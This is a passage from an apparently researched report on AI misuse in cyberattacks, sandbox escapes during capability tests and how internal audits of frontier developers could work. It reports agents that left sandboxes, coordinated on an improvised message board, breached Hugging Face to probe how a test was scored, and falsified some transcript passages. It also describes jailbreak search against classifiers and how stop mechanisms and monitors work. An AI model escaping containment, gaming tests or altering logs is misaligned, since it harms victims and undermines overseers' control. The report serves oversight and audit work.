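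The campaign therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that by late 2025 a commercial model could do much of the routine work of an intrusion under human direction. It also gives some evidence about safeguards, since Anthropic's monitoring eventually stopped the group after Claude's refusals had failed to.

### Better-documented attacks in 2026

By late 2026, police, government agencies and several security companies had provided evidence of AI-assisted intrusions. Many of the cases involved ARTEX, a free tool that connects to other companies' AI models and automates much of a break-in. Its author said it was for authorised security tests. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of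 AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four cases with numbers.

| Case | Targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
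| A gang in South Korea | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; police arrested seven suspects |
| Three South Korean banks | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |

These cases are better documented than GTG-1002 because different organisations found them, and none of the findings relies on the word of the company whose AI model the attackers used. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a China-aligned group, and the security company Huntress counted the compromised customers. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported on Vapor Panda.

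IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that the figure of more than 2,250 for the ConnectWise attack counts attempts to sign in, whereas Infosecurity Magazine described the attack as enabling access to that many customers. About 7% of the attempts are confirmed to have succeeded. Vapor Panda succeeded against at most about 5% of its known targets, unless some victims have yet to be found.

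That is far below the success rate on Zero Energy, although the comparison is rough. Real attackers often used cheaper models than GPT-6.2 Astra, and some of their targets had people watching the network. But attackers don't need a high success rate if each attempt is cheap. A group that tries 200 organisations and succeeds against 5% of them will break into ten.

Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents at work in October and November, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. As with GTG-1002, a model's report that it has broken into a system is weak evidence that it has, for both attackers and investigators.

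Some of the most prominent cases have less public evidence. In late November, an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack was "AI-enabled", citing the speed and nature of the activity. Speed alone cannot distinguish an AI model from an ordinary automated program, and the government had not named the tools or methods. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

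The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attacks had changed in speed, persistence and cost, but that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses and had not gained abilities beyond those of ordinary attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said on 1 December that attackers were using several AI tools to "accelerate and scale intrusions".

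Recorded misuse is much less advanced than what the institute saw in Zero Energy. The public cases mostly show attackers doing ordinary things faster, while the two OpenAI models did original research to get through a network with no known way in. Safeguards on the best models may explain this gap. Another possible reason is that so many organisations leave known weaknesses open that most attackers don't need original research.

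### The missing biological case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed attack in which an AI model gave someone important help in making or using a biological weapon, and no documented series of serious attempts like the one in cyber.

The absence of known attacks of this kind is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous rate of attacks. If capable models have been widely available for two years and every such attack would have become public, then seeing none puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1.5 a year. Even a far lower rate would be intolerable if one of the attacks could start a pandemic.

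Failed attempts would be more informative than attacks because they should be more common, but they are harder for the public to see. A bank can find evidence of an intruder in its own records, but when someone asks a model about a pathogen and then gives up, the evidence is mainly with the developer. Developers could publish how many accounts they banned over biology misuse and how many cases they referred to the police. An internal auditor could check those numbers and whether staff followed up on the most serious cases.

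### How long safeguards can contain a capability

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts because Claude ran on servers Anthropic controlled. No one can cut off users of an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its weights. Users can run the model without safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights, and they keep their copies even if the developer withdraws it. Safeguards at a few companies therefore limit access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too.

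AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

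The NCSC puts the lag at four to six months and expects open models to reach abilities like those of the two Astra models during 2027. Four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 is January to April 2027.

These dates are uncertain. The institute tested only two open-weight models and compared them on few ranges. It made no special effort to draw out their full ability, so the true gap may have been smaller. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

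Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it did not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most cyber-capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. An open model may catch up on one kind of cyber task while remaining well behind on another, so a single figure for open models' lag can mislead.

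A delay of a few months can still help defenders. A hypothetical company that halves the number of exploitable weaknesses in its systems every two months would have 25% of them left after four months and about 9% after seven. A company that fixes nothing would not benefit from either delay, however well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their models.

The delay also protects people less than the word "contain" suggests. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were cheap, fairly capable and rarely refused when attackers described the work as security testing. An older level of ability was enough for those attackers, so they did not have to wait for an open model to match the frontier. Attackers have also used commercial models, including Claude in the attack on the South Korean banks. Amazon saw ARTEX agents searching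 for other people's access keys to commercial models. A developer that checks its customers' identities carefully can still serve someone who has stolen an approved customer's key.

Safeguards at the leading companies remain worthwhile because they restrict access to the newest abilities, and each new model starts another period of protection. But how long that period lasts depends largely on companies that have made no commitment to extend it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the developer of GLM have not signed the White House accord, and perfect internal audits at the six companies that did would not delay the next open-weight release.

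The institute's estimate applies only to cyber, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other fields. If the lag in biology were similar, a delay of several months would help less, because defences against a new pathogen take longer to prepare than software patches. Developers who rely on classifiers to contain a biological capability should therefore say how long they expect the containment to last and what they expect others to have built by then.

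## The tests that broke into real companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task on its own.) Their assigned task was ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and nobody had told them to attack the company. They were supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

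### The warnings before the breach

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed this late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

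A week later the agents' activity knocked the internal system offline, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrative control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's staff or tools had therefore noticed something wrong at least three times before the July breach. An auditor who checked only whether the alarms worked would have found that they did, because the failure was mostly in how people responded. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

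Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to cyber tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and had already reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

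On 20 July, a week after the breach ended, OpenAI's investigators discovered the company's role in it. An alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems had led them to stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, some despite recognising that it was outside their task.

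Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

According to early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face for clues about this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

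METR's explanation is better supported than Hugging Face's, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer motives from recorded actions. But METR relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators also could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

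The remedy depends on the agents' goal. If their goal had been only to get the answers, OpenAI could have helped prevent a repeat by keeping the answers off the internet. If their goal was to satisfy a scorer, it would probably help more to remove the impossible tasks, or to give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done.

### Cases at other developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's July disclosure, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a later one. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) covers Meta's case. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by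 an executive at the security company Mitiga, is the source for several of the delays.

| Developer and date | Outside organisations affected | Stated cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Three breached | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left test machines online | Up to about three months before disclosure |
| Anthropic, May and August | The US State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications | A practice form failed to load, so the model used the real one | Up to about five months before disclosure |
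| Anthropic, 18 July | Philadelphia police, who received a fabricated tip | Unclear | 72 days before discovery |
| Meta, disclosed in August | One breached | A misconfiguration gave the model internet access | Unclear |
| Google, May | At least one breached | Unclear | About four months before confirmation |

The visa applications did little harm, since the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. But an audit limited to cyber evaluations would have missed the case, because the model was filling out a form rather than taking a hacking test.

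In Anthropic's cyber tests, the models were told they were in an offline simulation. An attack on a real company is less worrying from a model that was told this than from one that knows the target is real, though the company suffers the same damage.

By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more cases, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had identified. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but discovered only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

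In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests too. It then studied the behaviour in a full simulation, where no real system was at risk. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

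The pattern was the reverse in OpenAI's own simulated test, where GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the surrounding systems and GPT-6 Astra never did. One possible reason is that the institute counted completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness, so a weaker model may try and fail without being counted. Another is that a model may have recognized that it was being tested. Either way, seeing no attack attempts in one such test is a poor reason to run a model in a less isolated environment.

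### Why informative tests are risky

Developers learn the most from a capability test when the model is capable, its safeguards are off and the setting is realistic. Each of these conditions also makes an error more dangerous. A more capable model is more likely to find a flaw that the sandbox's builders did not know about. With the safeguards off, there is less to stop the model once it gets out. A realistic setting contains real software and working connections, which give the model more to exploit.

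Thorough elicitation makes the tests more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they could reason for longer. A short test would have been safer but more likely to underestimate what the models could do.

Running more agents also raises the chance of an escape. If one agent in 10,000 would try to leave its sandbox and succeed, a developer that ran 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of at least one escape. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and a discovery by one of them could spread to hundreds of others through the message board.

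Developers can reduce the conflict by switching off only the safeguards that interfere with the test. A classifier that blocks attack code has to be off when the test is to write attack code. But a monitor that halts a run when the model touches anything outside the test can stay on, because it does not lower the score of a model that stays within the test.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That reduction would not replace isolation, because a single attacker can be enough, and a hundredfold cut would still leave roughly seven of the 700.

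Disconnecting a range from the internet, as the UK institute did with Zero Energy, makes the test less realistic and may make the scores slightly too low. That is worth accepting for a model already rated Critical, because a higher score could not change the rating. The choice is harder for a model near a threshold, where a low score might lead the developer to release it with too few safeguards.

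### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the breach, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and shut down the internal research model that had done most of the damage. In its August report, it promised two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work and regular automated attempts to break its own defences, and said it planned to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every job in which a model has tools. OpenAI said the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed the improvements knowing what to look for, and staff had already received alerts in June and July.

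A better test of the changes came on 20 September, when a model in training got around the new network isolation, then only weeks old, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's new monitor caught the incident and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

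In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a model can produce output only while Control Room authorises its job. If someone orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies every request. The mechanism is part of the shared system that runs the models, so researchers do not have to remember to build their own.

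The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign and to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. During the July incident, the agents posted an average of about 550 messages and files an hour. Stopping a model's output also does not stop a program it has already started on somebody else's computer.

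On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account of safety from training to release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face incident showed sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached it.

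OpenAI also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to continue. Once employees start using a model internally, they may give it access to the internet, company messages and code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, both of which are harder to verify than the lack of a network connection.

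Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies have since promised to let outside assessors work inside them. The accord that followed in September commits them to controls against unintended hacking.

### What an auditor should check

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide that three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued in October, lists ten voluntary practices for such incidents, from preparation to public reporting. The practices are a reasonable basis for an audit, and the cases of 2026 suggest where to look most closely.

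The auditor should see evidence that a skilled team, or another model, has tried to get out of the test environment and failed. A diagram showing that the environment has no internet connection is not enough. She should also check who approves restarting the tests. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before resuming, whereas OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had compromised an internal system.

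Each test needs a written list of the outside systems the model may use, and the owners' permission if the model will do more there than an ordinary visitor could. The auditor can compare this list with the network logs. She should also check that the run ends if part of the test breaks, because Anthropic's model went to a real government website when the practice one failed.

Live monitoring needs records that the model cannot alter. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors use. An auditor could settle this for a sample of runs by comparing the transcripts with logs from a separate system. TechRadar adds that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out accounts and access keys, which agents used to enter other companies' systems.

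Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a run without asking the team that wants the result. The auditor can test this with an unannounced drill, timing the response from the first suspicious action to the last output. She should also read the decisions not to stop a run. The advice given on 27 June, for example, would have been an obvious thing to question.

When a contractor helps run a test, each company may assume the other has disconnected the machines. The contract should name one person responsible for the connection, who should check it immediately before the run. Both companies should be able to stop the test and should know who will contact any victims.

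The auditor should separate the time a company took to discover an incident from the time it then took to tell the victim. TechRadar reported that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system. If OpenAI took 80 of those days to discover the breach, it needs better detection, but if it took only four, the problem is its willingness to disclose.

The law does not reliably require companies to report such incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. In October the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official began designing a process for doing so, according to Hoefer.

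### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He claims this conduct violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. No court has ruled on the allegations.

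The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the suit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true, the delay was in deciding to intervene, and a 35-second stop would not have shortened it.

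OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The other developers' disclosures support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that its precautions were adequate. OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, June and July is probably the most damaging public evidence against it. The account is weaker evidence that the company acted knowingly, because OpenAI also says in it that the responsible leaders did not understand what was happening.

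Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could count violations differently, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But a court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

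The suit could also make companies more cautious about what they write down. California built much of its case on OpenAI's technical report and its answers to investigators, so lawyers for rival companies may advise them to investigate less thoroughly or publish less. METR was already worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report serious incidents would weaken the incentive to disclose less, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

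## Building the internal audit function

An internal auditor could have questioned OpenAI's decision in June to let its test run continue, but only if her annual audit plan covered incident response and she could read what the on-call staff had written. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed what internal auditors at a frontier developer should examine and have access to, who should employ them, and how often they should repeat their audits. Their proposal draws on practice in banking and other industries, but it includes no results from an AI company that has tried the design.

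### Three levels of audit

A model-level audit examines the model and the safeguards closest to it, for example by checking whether the biology tests found everything the model can do. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit covers decisions, including who may approve a release, what they knew when they approved it, and whether the board heard about objections.

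| Level | Example | Cost | Friction with releases | Findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the classifier still block dangerous requests when skilled people attack it? | High | High | Quickly |
| System | Does every product send its traffic through the classifier? | Medium | Medium | At a medium pace |
| Governance | Who approved the exemptions, and did the board know? | Low | Low | Slowly |

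Findings from model-level audits go out of date quickly because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. These audits also need scarce specialists, and they can delay a launch if the auditor wants a test repeated. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the system-level work with established methods, while a governance audit relies mostly on interviews and documents.

A company that bought only the cheapest level could learn very little about its real risk. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited. System-level audits are limited in a different way, because they can show that staff would notice a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

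The table's ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the governance rating looks optimistic for AI companies. Gomez and colleagues expect decision-making structures to change rarely, but Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, clarified it in April and changed its higher biological threshold in May. An auditor who had finished a review in January would have needed to redo much of it by June.

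### Staffing

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or "co-source" the work by keeping a small internal team that brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement, so a lower rating is better.

| Arrangement | Doubts about independence | Lack of expertise | Exposure of sensitive information | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
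| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

They favour an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outsiders. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

Co-sourcing has a weakness that the ratings don't capture. To protect secrets, a company may let only the chief audit executive see the most sensitive evidence, so the outside specialists have to rely on her answers. If she misunderstands a technical point or someone misleads her, the specialists' reputation gives credibility to a mistake they couldn't have caught.

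In-house audit teams have trouble finding people who understand both auditing and AI. The developer's own safety engineers are the obvious recruits, but an engineer should not audit a classifier they built the year before. Banks handle this conflict with a cooling-off period, during which new auditors do not audit their old work.

Internal audits take considerable staff time. An illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues gives 100 days to auditing the cyber capability tests, 100 to the safety classifier, and 80 to incident response. At about 220 working days per person a year, those three audits would occupy 1.3 people full-time, and they cover only part of what a developer needs to check.

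### Frequency

In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An auditor who reviewed a model-level control once a year would therefore cover about one release in three.

More frequent audits would take more time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditor's questions. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. They also suggest unscheduled rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. Even that is more than twice the eighteen days SecureBio had to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

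Some checks can run continuously. A script could compare the number of requests each product receives with the number the classifier screens, and alert the auditor if the two differ. If someone forgot to connect the classifier to a product, the auditor would learn about it within an hour instead of at the next annual visit. Someone would also have to check the script, but that is a much smaller job.

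Updating the audit plan takes fewer resources than carrying out more audits. The IIA's standards call for a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. A quarterly review seems like the minimum for cybersecurity, because the threat can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic described attackers who closely directed Claude's work, and by November it reported that Claude had done most of the work in a spying campaign.

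### Access to sensitive information

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as policies and board minutes, shows what the company intends. Procedural information shows how the company has designed a control. Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice. Technical information covers logs, test results and the model itself.

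An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a control would work if staff followed the instructions, but not whether they do. Auditors of the 737 MAX, for example, found that Boeing staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Professional standards therefore distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient evidence, from "limited assurance", which an auditor can give after narrower checks. A developer that withholds its logs should get only limited assurance, and the audit report should explain why.

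Developers need to take precautions when auditors examine the most sensitive material. One option is a clean room, where auditors work on machines that have no outside connection and no way to copy files, and the company logs everything they do. A developer can also limit how long assessors have access and how many queries they may send. OpenAI set such limits in 2025 when it let Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, read the private reasoning of two models.

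### A plan for a biological classifier

The next two plans apply this scheme to hypothetical developers. The sample sizes and time limits are suggestions, since no standard sets them.

| Part of the plan | Biological classifier |
|---|---|
| Control | A classifier screens every request and answer, except for organisations with an approved exemption |
| Evidence requested | Billing and network records that show every product using the model; classifier logs; exemption files; results of earlier attacks |
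| Sample | Every product; 300 random requests from the traffic records; every exemption; 300 new dangerous requests written by outside specialists |
| Test | Send a harmless marker phrase, which the classifier has instructions to block, through each product; match the sampled traffic with classifier decisions; run the new requests; give two outside teams 200 hours each to find a universal jailbreak |
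| Pass criterion | The classifier blocks the marker in every product; no sampled request went unscreened without an exemption; none of the 300 new requests gets a dangerous answer; every exemption has two approvals and an end date; neither team finds a universal jailbreak |
| Who receives the report | The board committee and the external auditor, with the hazardous text held in a clean room; the head of safeguards, for repairs; the public, in a summary |

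The auditor builds the list of products from billing records because the product teams could forget to list one. Sampling traffic would probably miss that product too. If an unscreened product carries 0.1% of the traffic, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 random requests comes from it (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). Testing each product with the marker phrase reveals the gap at once, without anyone having to handle a dangerous question.

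The auditor should also confirm that the model and classifier she tested are the ones customers use. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check that compares short codes computed from the tested and deployed files, which differ if anyone has changed the files. A further sample of harmless biology questions would show whether the classifier passes only because it blocks nearly everything.

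### No failures in 300 samples

If none of the 300 new requests gets a dangerous answer, and they can be treated as independent random samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can't say that the rate is zero. The calculation is the same as for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs, here with (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05.

At a 1% failure rate, 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests would get through. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. If there were one failure in the original 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

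The requests also have to be independent. An auditor might reach 300 by writing ten versions of each of 30 questions. If the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, she has only about 30 independent samples, and the upper limit is closer to 10%.

Attackers break the assumption of random sampling because they look for requests that work. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past the classifier. The auditor's 300 requests would miss it about 74% of the time. An attacker who tries new wordings at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average, which a program could make in an afternoon if the company did not ban the account. The attacker could then reuse the successful wording and share it. The failure rate in the auditor's pool of requests would still be 0.1%, but the attacker's success rate would be close to 100%, at least until the company noticed.

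The plan therefore gives two teams time to attack the classifier and change their approach as they learn. Their result can't be expressed as a percentage, so the auditor should report it with the effort behind it, stating that two teams with certain skills and access found nothing in 200 hours each. A board member can then ask whether a real attacker might spend 2,000 hours.

### A plan for restricted cyber access

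The control in the other plan is a programme like OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives vetted defenders a model with fewer cyber refusals.

| Part of the plan | Restricted cyber access |
|---|---|
| Control | Only vetted users can reach the less restricted model, and the company withdraws access after misuse or a change of circumstances |
| Evidence requested | The live list of accounts with this permission; application files; login records; alerts and the staff's responses; stored conversations from flagged accounts |
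| Sample | Every account, matched with an approval; 60 random application files; the 20 heaviest users; every alert from the past quarter |
| Test | Repeat the vetting for the sampled files; review the heaviest users' work and the responses to alerts; apply in the name of an invented company; have a hired team misuse an approved account against a closed cyber range |
| Pass criterion | Every account has an approval; every sampled file has proof of identity and purpose; staff investigated every alert and reject the invented company; they suspend the misused account within an hour and still have its conversations |
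| Who receives the report | The board committee and the external auditor, in full; the heads of the access programme and of security, for repairs; victims of any real misuse, immediately |

If the auditor finds no faults in sixty files, the true fault rate could still be nearly 5%. She should report the results for the 20 heaviest users separately, because she chose them for their risk and they do not represent the rest.

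File checks won't reveal a stolen account, because the account holder's application is still valid. The plan therefore includes the staged misuse, which also tests whether the evidence is preserved. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company deletes the relevant conversations on its normal schedule before investigators get to them, and suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for instance for 90 days.

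Someone should confirm just before the exercise that the cyber range is closed to the internet, because OpenAI has described two outside cyber tests in which its models had internet access, deliberately in one and by mistake in the other.

### What differs between the two fields

In biology, an audit file can itself be dangerous. A transcript that proves a classifier failed may contain an answer someone could use to cause harm, so most board members should read a description of its severity instead of the transcript. They then depend on a few specialists to describe it fairly.

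Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists are scarce, and a developer may already employ the best of them. For example, Deloitte's staff wrote or graded much of the evidence on Claude Opus 4, so a second opinion from the same team would add little. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That standard is demanding for biology, so a more practical minimum is that nobody assesses a classifier they helped to build.

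Biological tests stay useful longer than cybersecurity tests because software updates don't change how a virus grows. An auditor can reuse a good set of questions for as long as it stays secret and out of the training data.

Cybersecurity has more qualified people than biosecurity because companies have hired penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission) for decades. But cybersecurity tests become outdated much sooner, as OpenAI's experience with browser flaws showed, so an auditor should budget for new tests in each audit.

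Cyber controls also protect people doing urgent work. If the staged misuse led staff to suspend a whole group of accounts, a hospital could lose access while repairing its network. One person outside the access team should know about the exercise and be able to end it.

### Legal duties and voluntary schemes

Several laws and proposals now call for somebody to check a developer's controls, but they differ in who does the checking and against what.

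| Scheme | Force | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | Voluntary route to compliance with a law | Whoever the company makes responsible | Whether its management of serious risks is adequate |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | A third party | Compliance with the law's rules for large developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal team and an outside auditor | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
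| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Independent specialists | The company's claims and practices, at one of four levels of assurance |
| Embedded assessments | Agreement with the developer | Outside researchers working inside the company | Whatever the agreement covers |

Commitment 8 of the code comes closest to requiring internal audit. A company that signs must assign responsibility for this kind of check and ensure that the results reach its board or an equivalent body. But the company can give the job to an audit team, a consultant or someone else, so the commitment does not guarantee independence. Charnock and colleagues point out that a separate part of the code requires qualified independent evaluators to test models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

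Illinois law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the same section of the law, so the developer cannot choose an insider for this audit. An auditor could find that a developer had broken its own framework, but would have less basis for criticizing one that followed a weak framework. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. The state added laws on AI auditors in 2026.

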